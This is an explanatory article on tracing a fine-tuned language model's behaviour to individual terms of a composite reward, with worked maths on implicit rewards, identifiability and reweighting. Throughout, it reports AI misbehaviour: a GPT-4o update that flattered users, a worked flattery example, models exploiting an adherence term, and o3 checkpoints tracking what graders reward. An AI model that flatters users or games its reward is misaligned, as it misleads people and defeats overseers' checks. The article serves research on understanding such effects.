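# Attributing a fine-tuned language model's behaviour to individual terms of a composite reward

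## How several rewards become one training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further to become a usable assistant. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds of reward.

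Developers usually want a model's answers to have several qualities at once, such as being correct, readable and liked by users. They score each quality separately and add up the scores. After training, the model may have a habit that nobody intended, and the developers then want to know which of the scores produced it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

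### Terms and weights

A composite reward is the single number that training uses when there are several criteria. Each criterion is a reward term, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, rᵢ is the score on criterion i, and wᵢ is that term's nominal weight, the coefficient the designers gave it. The pattern is common. *ReasonXL* (2026), which concerns reasoning in German, Italian, Spanish and French, combines accuracy with scores for staying in the right language (weight 0.2) and for format (weight 0.1). *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) has nine terms, of which eight are rule-based checks on the form of the output and the ninth is another language model's assessment of the content.

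A four-term reward from Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, shows the parts at work. Their method trains a model to begin each mathematics problem with a "preplan", a short analysis of what kind of problem it is and where the pitfalls lie. A plan and a worked solution follow. The reward has these terms:

| Term | What it scores | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The final answer, with partial credit for a sound path to a wrong one | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 to 0.5 |
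| Adherence | How closely the plan follows the preplan, in a language model's rating | 0 to 0.1 |
| Format | Whether the required sections appear once each and in order | 0 or 0.3 |
| Style | Signs that the preplan is already computing the solution | 0 to −0.4 |

The terms depend on one another. Wang and Zhang included the style penalty partly because a model could otherwise exploit the adherence term by writing the derivation into the preplan, which the plan would then match trivially.

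Adding the terms up also loses information. Suppose a response has the right answer and a plan that follows the preplan perfectly, but its format is broken and its preplan is two points over the threshold for the style penalty, which subtracts 0.1 per point. Its reward is 1 + 0.1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.9. Another response has a wrong answer with full partial credit, an equally faithful plan, a clean format and no penalty. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the training algorithm receives the same number for both.

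### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, written π(y|x): the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The model at the start of this stage is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for keeping the policy near its starting point. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to the text it was trained on, and a policy without any restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for drifting. For each prompt, training seeks the policy with the highest value of

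(average of R(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy shifts probability towards responses that were rare under π_ref. The divergence is multiplied by the coefficient β, and the product that is subtracted is called the KL penalty.

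This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The idea is to consider moving a small amount of probability from one response to another. The objective's gain per unit of probability added to response y is R(x, y) − β(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1). At the best policy, this gain must be equal for all responses, since otherwise a further move would improve the objective. So log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals R(x, y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the formula.

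The factor π_ref(y|x) carries over the reference policy's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under that policy stays at zero whatever its reward. The exponential then scales each response's probability according to its reward, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes as an exponential tilt of the base policy. Z(x) is the sum of the tilted values over all possible responses, and dividing by it turns them back into probabilities. Because of this division, a response that earns a positive reward can still become less likely if others earn more.

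The size of the tilt depends on β. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The policy stays close to the reference when β is large and concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β approaches zero. The reward terms enter the formula only through their total, R. Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for R. This gives the implicit reward, which is the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, and it is determined only up to a constant for each prompt.

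### From the formula to a training run

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Training instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of three operations in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*. The current policy generates rollouts, which are responses or longer sequences of actions. The scoring procedures compute a reward for each rollout, and the algorithm then updates the policy's parameters.

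Wang and colleagues derive the form of the update. For every rollout there is a direction in which to change the parameters so that this rollout becomes more likely. The algorithm multiplies that direction by

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and averages over the rollouts. In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty is usually spread over the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time), while the reward arrives once, at the end of the response. In the simplest version of the method that one number then applies to every token. An odd turn of phrase in a correct answer gets the same push as the correct answer itself, even if no term was meant to score phrasing.

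Most algorithms compare rollouts, since a reward of 0.9 means little without knowing what else the policy could have earned. Wang and Zhang used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, eight in their case, and gives each an advantage based on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. This is one of several steps that can make a term's effective weight, its actual influence on the update, differ from its nominal weight.

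A real run differs from the formula in ways that matter for attribution. It ends after a fixed amount of training (500 steps for Wang and Zhang), whether or not the policy has reached the optimum. Each update also changes the experience collected in later rounds, as Zhang and colleagues note. A term with a strong early influence can therefore affect which behaviours still appear in later rollouts, and the other terms can only score behaviours that appear.

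### Three meanings of "which term drove this?"

The question in the heading is ambiguous, and people who disagree about the answer may be answering different questions.

Score attribution identifies which terms added points to a given output's reward. This takes only simple arithmetic with the scoring rules and doesn't involve the trained model. For example, a solution that earned 1.4 under the reward of Wang and Zhang got 1 for its answer, 0.3 for its format and 0.1 for adherence.

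Causal attribution compares the model's behaviour across two training runs, one with the original reward and one with a term removed or given a different weight. Usually only one of these runs exists, so the comparison requires either a second run or an argument about how that run would have gone.

Internal attribution means identifying which criterion, if any, the finished model represents and acts on. That criterion may not be one the designers wrote down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent whose only reward came from collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to pursue the coin. A language model might similarly track whatever it believes its grader rewards. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues took checkpoints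 from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, so that the copies held opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. The copies' coding style tended to follow those beliefs, more strongly at later checkpoints. For a model like that, "the correctness term" and "the approval term" could both be wrong internal attributions.

The three answers differed in a case at OpenAI. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could select. Investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and the Nerdy reward tended to favour those with the words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Score attribution therefore points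 fairly clearly to the Nerdy reward when a goblin appears under the Nerdy prompt.

Mentions of goblins also rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion, although the Nerdy reward applied only with that prompt. Score attribution therefore assigns none of the goblins in these samples to the Nerdy reward, but causal attribution points to it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy condition to the rest, and that reusing the model's own outputs as fine-tuning data could then reinforce it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the two rates rose together. OpenAI does not report a run that left out only the Nerdy reward, and its remedy combined removing the reward with filtering creature words out of the training data. Either way, the internal question of whether the model learned something general about being playful, or only a habit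 attached to a few words, remains open.

### An example with three responses

Cases like these are too complex for exact answers, but a smaller example can be calculated. Suppose a user shows a model some work and asks whether it is right. The model can give only three responses. Response A is blunt and correct, B is flattering and correct, and C is flattering and wrong. The composite reward has two terms, correctness and user approval, each with weight 1, and β is also 1. Training reaches the optimum exactly.

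| Response | Reference probability | Correctness | Approval | R | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt, correct | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.330 |
| B: flattering, correct | 0.300 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.538 |
| C: flattering, wrong | 0.200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.132 |

Multiplying each reference probability by exp(R) gives 1.359 for A, 2.217 for B and 0.544 for C. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 4.120, gives the trained probabilities in the last column. The probability of response A fell despite its reward of 1 because B's reward was 2.

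Training raised the probability that the model flatters the user from 0.300 + 0.200 = 0.500 to 0.538 + 0.132 = 0.670. The approval term is an obvious candidate for the cause, since it gave a point to both flattering responses, B and C, and none to the blunt one. But only B became more likely, and B also got a point for correctness. C, which had only approval in its favour, became less likely. How much of the rise of 0.170 is due to each term?

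## What the finished model reveals about its reward

Suppose an investigator has no record of the reward but can compute the exact probability of every response under both models from the example, the reference policy and the trained one. The investigator can still work out how the total reward ranked the responses to a prompt and how much it differed between them. But the investigator can't learn anything from the two models about how that total was divided into terms without a list of candidate terms and a way to score them.

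### Inverting the optimum

Dividing both sides of the formula for the optimal policy by π_ref(y|x) and taking logarithms gives

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = R(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Multiplying by β and moving the last term across gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues used this rearrangement in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train models on human comparisons without a separate reward network. Anyone with both models and β can compute the first term on the right, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when subtracting one response's reward from another's.

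| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt, correct | 0.500 | 0.330 | −0.416 | 1 |
| B: flattering, correct | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.584 | 2 |
| C: flattering, wrong | 0.200 | 0.132 | −0.416 | 1 |

With β equal to 1, the log-ratios show that B earned exactly one point more than A and C, which tied. Adding log Z = 1.416 to each log-ratio would recover the original totals of 1, 2 and 1, but the investigator doesn't know log Z. The negative log-ratios show only that A and C earned less than B, and are not evidence of a penalty.

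Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one equals β times a log-ratio with no added term. The result assumes that π_ref gives every response a positive probability and that β is fixed. This reward is the one for which Z(x) is 1, and in the example its values are −0.416, 0.584 and −0.416.

The calculation gives an implicit reward for any model, even one trained without a reward, only to imitate example texts. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that every policy is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. An investigator therefore needs separate reasons to believe that training maximised a reward under a KL penalty and got close to the optimum before reading the implicit reward as the one the developers used.

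### What stays undetermined

The missing constant makes some terms undetectable. A term that gives every response to a prompt the same score raises all the totals equally and leaves the policy on that prompt unchanged. For example, a format term has no effect on a prompt where every possible response has the right format. The missing constant also rules out comparisons across prompts. An implicit reward of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another does not mean that the first response scored higher.

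The common scale of the reward and β also can't be determined from the finished model, because the optimal policy depends only on R/β. Weights of 1 with β = 1 produce the same policy as weights of 0.1 with β = 0.1. An investigator who finds β in the training configuration can remove this ambiguity.

The finished model reveals much less about how its reward was split into terms than about the total. Let r₁ and r₂ be two terms with their weights already multiplied in, and let h(x, y) be any function of the prompt and the response. The terms r₁ + h and r₂ − h have the same sum as r₁ and r₂, so they lead to the same policy. For example, choosing h = r₂ moves the entire reward into the first term and leaves the second at zero.

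With two reward terms and three responses, there are six unknown scores. The trained policy provides only two independent numbers, because its three probabilities must sum to 1. That leaves four numbers undetermined, namely the constant for the prompt and the values of h for A, B and C. Each additional term adds three unknowns and no new data.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat an ambiguity in the reward as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. Any of the candidate rewards can be used to reproduce the trained policy, since that policy is optimal under all of them. But the candidates can give different answers about how the model would behave without the second term. If that term is user approval, removing it leaves a policy trained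 on correctness alone, whereas if h has moved everything into the first term, removing the second changes nothing.

### One policy, several rewards

An even simpler reward, with only one term, would produce the same trained probabilities in this example. Suppose that term assigns 1 to response B and 0 to A and C. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(R) gives 0.500, 0.815 and 0.200, which sum to 1.515. Dividing by that sum gives 0.330, 0.538 and 0.132, as before. The two rewards, (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 0), differ by the same constant, 1, for every response to the prompt.

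The single term could be almost anything that sets B apart. For example, B might be the only response with a worked explanation, and the term might reward explanations. The probability of flattery would then rise from 0.500 to 0.670, just as it did with the approval term, even though no part of the reward concerns flattery or approval. So one cannot tell from the trained policy whether approval was rewarded.

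The single term could also combine the two original criteria. Yamashita and colleagues study tasks such as code generation, where several automatic checks apply to each response. They distinguish weighted sums of the checks from an all-pass reward, which is given only if the response passes every check. An all-pass reward for correctness and approval gives (0, 1, 0). Here, a developer who rewarded only responses with both qualities would end up with a model identical to that of a developer who rewarded each quality separately.

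With more varied responses, we could tell those two developers apart. Suppose the model could also give response D, which is blunt and wrong. The sum would be (1, 2, 1, 0) and the all-pass reward (0, 1, 0, 0). These no longer differ by a constant, so they would lead to different policies. But a single grader that awarded 1, 2, 1 and 0 points on some other basis would still match the sum exactly. Extra responses can narrow down the total reward, but a single term could always produce the same total.

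### Identifiability in tasks with many steps

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. Its central theoretical question is which rewards are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer it for an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward f(s, a) at each step. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step and receives a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its choices, scaled by a coefficient λ. The KL penalty in language-model training amounts to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref for each choice. If the investigator has the reference policy, that extra reward is known and the same reasoning applies.

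The entropy bonus makes it easier to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour. An agent without the bonus can take the best action every time, and that behaviour fits many different rewards, including a constant one. In the three-response example, such an agent would always give response B, so an observer would learn that B ranked first but not by how much. With the bonus, the agent sometimes chooses the other options too, and an observer can infer from the proportions how much better one option is than another.

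Even then, a large ambiguity remains. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and makes v(s) the value of each state. The value is the discounted total, including the entropy bonus, that an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards. The reward is

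f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The policy does not constrain v. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, of which the policy fixes n(k − 1), leaving one free number per state. If the only state is a single prompt and the actions are whole responses, that free number is the familiar constant.

Cao and colleagues also show that most of this freedom disappears if an observer knows λ and sees two agents with the same reward but sufficiently different discount rates or environments. The observer can then identify the reward up to one overall constant. This improves knowledge only of the total reward. Comparing two models trained on the same composite reward adds no constraint on h, however different their environments. To separate the terms by comparing models, the developers would have to change the terms' weights between training runs,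 as in ablation.

Skalse and colleagues reach a matching result for policies that are optimal under an entropy bonus and for Boltzmann-rational policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled advantage. Either kind of policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function Φ, so the agent gains reward on entering a state with high Φ and loses it on leaving. Redistribution shifts reward among the states that can follow the same action without changing the average. In plain text generation, the chosen token fully determines the next state, so redistribution can only alter rewards for impossible transitions.

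These theorems describe the best case. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems assume unlimited data and behaviour that follows the assumed rule exactly, but in practice the rule is usually somewhat wrong. An investigator who can only sample text from a model also faces an estimation problem, which a later section covers.

### Whole responses and single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so it is tempting to look for the reward of each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what the log-ratio of a token measures. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which leads to the state s′. At the optimum,

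β log(π(token|s)/π_ref(token|s)) = r(s, token) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of a state, here the reward still to come minus the KL penalty. A token's log-ratio therefore mixes two things: any reward paid at that token, and the change in the model's prospects. This is potential shaping again, with V as the potential.

Summed over a response, the values cancel in pairs. Each V(s′) reappears with the opposite sign at the next token, and the value of a finished response is zero. Only the value of the prompt is left over:

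R(x, y) = β × (sum of the tokens' log-ratios) + V(x)

V(x) equals β log Z(x), so the total reward for a response can be recovered to the same extent as before, but its distribution over the tokens cannot.

The example shows that a token's log-ratio can be misleading. The model first chooses a blunt or a flattering opening. A blunt opening always leads to A. After a flattering one, the model chooses between correct content (B) and wrong content (C), which have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the reference policy. The model receives the whole reward at the end, but the flattering opening already has a log-ratio of 0.293 because it raises the value from 1.416 to log(0.6e² + 0.4e) = 1.709. Correct content then adds 0.291, for a total of 0.584.

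The single-term reward that favours only B, perhaps for its worked explanation, also produces a log-ratio of 0.293 at the flattering opening. Under that reward, the opening gains probability only because it leads to B. The 0.293 therefore does not establish that the reward favoured flattery itself.

Token log-ratios can still help locate what training changed. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k and a management position. They computed the token log-ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on human comparisons of summaries. The log-ratios stood out at the erroneous words and kept similar values in the rest of the text. This was a qualitative check on a few examples, and the model was trained on overall preferences, so the result offers no evidence about separating one criterion from another.

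The cancellation fails for agents that call tools or talk to users, because the next state depends partly on outside replies. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, prove that the summed log-ratios then differ from the reward by terms that involve the unknown values, so the two models are not enough to recover even the total reward. Each log-ratio, multiplied by β, still equals the optimal advantage of an action, which is how good the action is relative to the value of the state where the agent takes it.

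Oh and colleagues tested this quantity on five benchmarks and four families of models, using pairs of publicly released checkpoints. It picked out successful runs and predicted failures better than measures of the model's confidence did, and it also outperformed reward models trained for the purpose. The log-ratios of real models evidently carry information about the quality of actions. However, the tests measured success at tasks and did not compare the log-ratios with the rewards that the developers had used.

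### Regression on known terms

The investigator can recover the split by bringing in outside knowledge. Suppose they know which terms the reward could have contained and can score any response on each of them. With R written as a weighted sum, the log-ratio at the optimum is

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = (w₁/β) r₁(x, y) + … + (wₙ/β) rₙ(x, y) − log Z(x)

The left side comes from the two models, and the scores from the scoring rules. This leaves an ordinary linear regression whose unknowns are the coefficients wᵢ/β, which are the same for all prompts, and a separate intercept for each prompt, −log Z(x).

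In the example, let a be the coefficient of correctness, b that of approval, and c the intercept. The three responses give three equations:

- Response A: a + c = −0.416
- Response B: a + b + c = 0.584
- Response C: b + c = −0.416

Subtracting the equation for A from the one for B gives b = 1. Subtracting the equation for C from the one for B gives a = 1. Substituting these values gives c = −1.416, which is −log Z. Since β = 1, a and b equal the original weights. If β were unknown, the investigator would still learn that the two weights were equal. The next section calculates how much of the rise in flattery each term accounts for.

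Now add a third candidate term that scores (0, 1, 0), such as the one for worked explanations, with coefficient d. The equation for B becomes a + b + d + c = 0.584 and the other two stay the same. Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Every choice of d gives a solution, with a = b = 1 − d and c = −1.416 + d:

| Correctness (a) | Approval (b) | Explanation (d) | Intercept (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
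| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.416 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.916 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.416 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.584 |

All four rows reproduce the log-ratios exactly. In the last one, the reward penalises approval, and the model still became more flattering.

The solution is no longer unique because the terms are collinear. For these responses, the explanation score equals the correctness score plus the approval score minus 1. The intercept absorbs the 1, so the other terms can already reproduce any effect of the new one. Adding response D, which is blunt, wrong and without an explanation, would remove the collinearity, because its explanation score is 0 and the formula would require −1.

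Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition for rewards that are linear in known features. They say these features may be hand-designed reward terms. Two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when a certain matrix maps their difference to zero. The matrix measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. When the actions are whole responses, it is proportional to the covariance of the terms' scores within a prompt, averaged over prompts. The weights are therefore unique only if no weighted combination of the terms is constant across the responses to each prompt.

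The kernel does not depend on the weights, so if two terms are indistinguishable on a set of prompts and responses, examining a model trained with different weights will not help separate them. The investigator needs responses on which the terms disagree, and can write them by hand because both models assign a probability to any text. But training adjusted the policy on its own rollouts, so the formula is least reliable for text that the model would hardly ever have produced.

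### Conditions for the regression

Besides terms that vary independently within prompts, the regression needs a policy trained to its optimum, the correct reference policy and a complete list of reward terms. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

The formula describes the optimum for a policy that can set the probability of every response separately. A trained network may not reach it, because its parameters affect many responses at once and training stops after a fixed number of steps. If early stopping had halved every log-ratio in the example, the regression would return 0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the right proportion between the terms. But if the model learned to flatter faster than it learned to be correct, approval would seem to have more weight than it did. Some training methods also replace the KL penalty with clipping, which limits how far an update can change a probability.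 Oh and colleagues show that when the ratio π/π_ref stays close to 1, the divergence is small too. This bounds the distance between the models but doesn't establish that the log-ratio is a linear function of the reward.

The reference policy, the model from which reinforcement learning starts, has often already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues note that most developers do not release such intermediate checkpoints, so an outsider may have to use an earlier model instead. Suppose the earlier model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and supervised fine-tuning moved them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-ratios against the earlier model are −0.598, 0.990 and −0.416, and the regression gives correctness a weight of 1.41 and approval a weight of 1.59. Both weights are too high, and approval now appears to be the heavier term, because the regression attributes the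 effect of supervised fine-tuning to the reward.

Omitting a term from the regression can give the other terms the wrong weights, and the fit does not always reveal the error. If the investigator tests approval alone, least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1, and the fitted values miss the log-ratios of B and C by 0.5 each. But if the true reward depended only on worked explanations and the investigator tested only correctness and approval, the regression would return weights of 1 and 1 with a perfect fit, although neither term was in the reward. A perfect fit is guaranteed with three responses and three unknowns. Using many more responses than unknowns makes the fit a real test, but it can reveal a missing term only if the listed terms cannot reproduce its scores on those responses.

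## Calculating each term's effect when its scores are known

Suppose the investigator knows β, all the terms and their weights, and can score any response on every term. If the policy is at its optimum, the investigator needs only the policy's own responses to calculate the effect of changing or removing one term, without another training run. Dividing a joint effect among several terms is harder, because their effects on the frequency of a behaviour do not simply add up.

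### Additive log-odds and non-additive frequencies

The odds of response y against response y′ are the ratio of their probabilities, from which Z(x) cancels. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimum gives

log(π(y|x)/π(y′|x)) − log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′))/β

The left side is the change in log-odds that training produced. On the right side, each term contributes its weight times the difference between its two scores, divided by β, regardless of the other terms. In the example, B and A tie on correctness and differ by one point on approval, so the log-odds of B against A rise by exactly 1, and the odds go from 0.6 to 1.63. For C against A, correctness contributes −1 and approval +1, so the odds stay at 0.4.

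*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) use the same fact to combine policies trained on one reward each into a policy for several rewards. Both add the models' log-probabilities for the next token. Shi and colleagues compared such combinations with models trained directly on the weighted sum of rewards. The combinations did at least as well on summaries of Reddit posts, but worse when the two goals were harmlessness and humour. This is loose evidence that additivity holds in real networks, because Shi and colleagues compared reward scores, not log-odds.

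Frequencies behave differently. The table gives the optimal policy for each possible set of terms in the example.

| Terms in the reward | A: blunt, correct | B: flattering, correct | C: flattering, wrong | Flattery (B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Correctness | 0.572 | 0.343 | 0.084 | 0.428 |
| Approval | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 | 0.670 |

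Approval adds 0.139 to the probability of B when it is the only term, and 0.195 when correctness is already included. Because the three responses share one normaliser, a term's effect on B depends on how the other terms score A and C. The effect also depends on the starting level. One extra unit of log-odds raises a behaviour from 50% of responses to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* when they measured how a user's wrong suggestion affects a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They recorded both the shift in log-odds towards the suggested option and whether the answer changed. The answer can switch to the suggested option only if the shift is at least as large as the original answer's lead over that option. A model whose original answers have larger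 leads may therefore switch less often, even if the suggestion shifts its log-odds just as far.

In the example, even the log-odds of flattery as a whole are additive, because both flattering responses have the same approval score. Approval contributes +1 and correctness −0.291, in either order. Most behaviours cover many responses whose scores vary on every term, so only the log-odds between individual responses are guaranteed to be additive.

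### The effect of a small change in weight

Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so that the behaviour's frequency F is the average of g under the policy. Increasing wᵢ slightly raises log π(y|x) at the rate rᵢ(x, y)/β, minus the rate at which log Z(x) grows, which is the policy's average of rᵢ divided by β. Multiplying by g(x, y)π(y|x) and summing over all responses gives

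∂F/∂wᵢ = (average of g × rᵢ − average of g × average of rᵢ)/β = Cov(g, rᵢ)/β

The covariance is positive when responses with the behaviour tend to score higher on the term. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the formula for a change in the strength of the whole reward, and the proof for a single weight is the same. Since g is 0 or 1, the covariance can also be written as

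Cov(g, rᵢ) = F(1 − F) × (average rᵢ with the behaviour − average rᵢ without it)

Under the reference policy, half the responses flatter. Every blunt response is correct, but only 60% of the flattering ones are. The covariance of flattery with correctness is therefore 0.25 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.100, and with approval it is 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.250. The correctness term discourages flattery even though its scoring rule doesn't mention it. A term that rewarded length would likewise encourage flattery if flattering responses were longer.

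With many prompts, the investigator needs to calculate the covariance within each prompt and then average the results. Pooling all the responses first can mislead. If responses to essays contain more flattery and get higher approval scores than responses to arithmetic questions, the pooled covariance will be positive even if a flattering response never scores higher on approval than a blunt one to the same prompt. If the developers logged the scores during training, the investigator can also calculate the covariances from those records.

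The formula is exact only for very small changes. At the trained policy, the covariance with approval is 0.221, so extrapolating linearly to a weight of zero predicts that flattery would fall to 0.449, while the correct figure is 0.428. The formula can also get the direction wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every flattering response earns 1 point, while the others usually earn 0 and occasionally earn a large reward R. If R is 10 and one non-flattering response in a hundred earns it, non-flattering responses average 0.1 points. The covariance under the reference policy is therefore positive, and with β = 10 training raises flattery from 50% to 52%. With β = 1, however, the rare responses that earn 10 points take most of the probability, and flattery falls to about 1%.

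Shapira and colleagues also tested the sign of the effect on real models. They took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had another model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the formula's prediction of the sign, although the test selected among answers instead of training with reinforcement learning, and used a single learned reward instead of several terms.

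### Simulating removal by reweighting

For the complete removal of a term there is an exact formula. At the optimum, term i contributes a factor of exp(wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/β) to each response's probability. Dividing by that factor and rescaling gives the optimum for the remaining terms:

π₋ᵢ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × exp(−wᵢrᵢ(x, y)/β)

Shapira and colleagues use the same algebra to add a penalty for agreement to an existing reward.

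To apply it, the investigator samples responses from the trained policy, gives each one the importance weight v = exp(−wᵢrᵢ/β), and calculates the weighted share of responses that show the behaviour. The normaliser cancels in this ratio. Suppose 1,000 samples from the example contain 330 of A, 538 of B and 132 of C. Removing the approval term leaves each A with a weight of 1 and gives each flattering response (B or C) a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368. The 670 flattering responses then have a total weight of 246.5, so the estimated frequency of flattery is 246.5/(330 + 246.5) = 0.428, which matches the table.

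Others have used reweighting to imitate training runs without performing them. For agents whose parameters are inaccessible, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples a frozen model's trajectories with weights that depend on their expected reward. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the strength of the KL penalty after training by mixing the log-probabilities of the reference and trained models. They report that the result behaves much like a model retrained with that penalty. Their method needs no reward scores, but it strengthens or weakens all the reward terms together, so isolating one term still requires that term's scores.

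### When the estimate fails

A few samples may carry a large share of the total weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σv)²/Σv², which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single sample dominates. It is 790 for the 1,000 samples above. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that importance-weighted estimates usually have a higher variance, and that raising the weights to a power η between 0 and 1 reduces it but adds some bias. The bias here comes from estimating a smaller change to the reward. Since v^η = exp(−ηwᵢrᵢ/β), an η of 0.5 gives the effect of halving the term's weight instead of removing it.

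A more serious problem is that some responses may never appear in the sample. With β = 0.1 in the example, the trained policy gives B almost all the probability and A less than one part in 10,000. Without approval, flattery would have a frequency of 0.375. But 1,000 samples will probably contain no A, and the estimate is then 1. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the error, because every sample is flattering and has the same weight. A has about a 7% chance of appearing. If it appears once, it outweighs the other 999 samples combined, and the estimate drops to 0.04.

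This problem is especially likely with penalties, because successful training has made the penalised responses rare, and those are the responses that would return if the penalty were removed.

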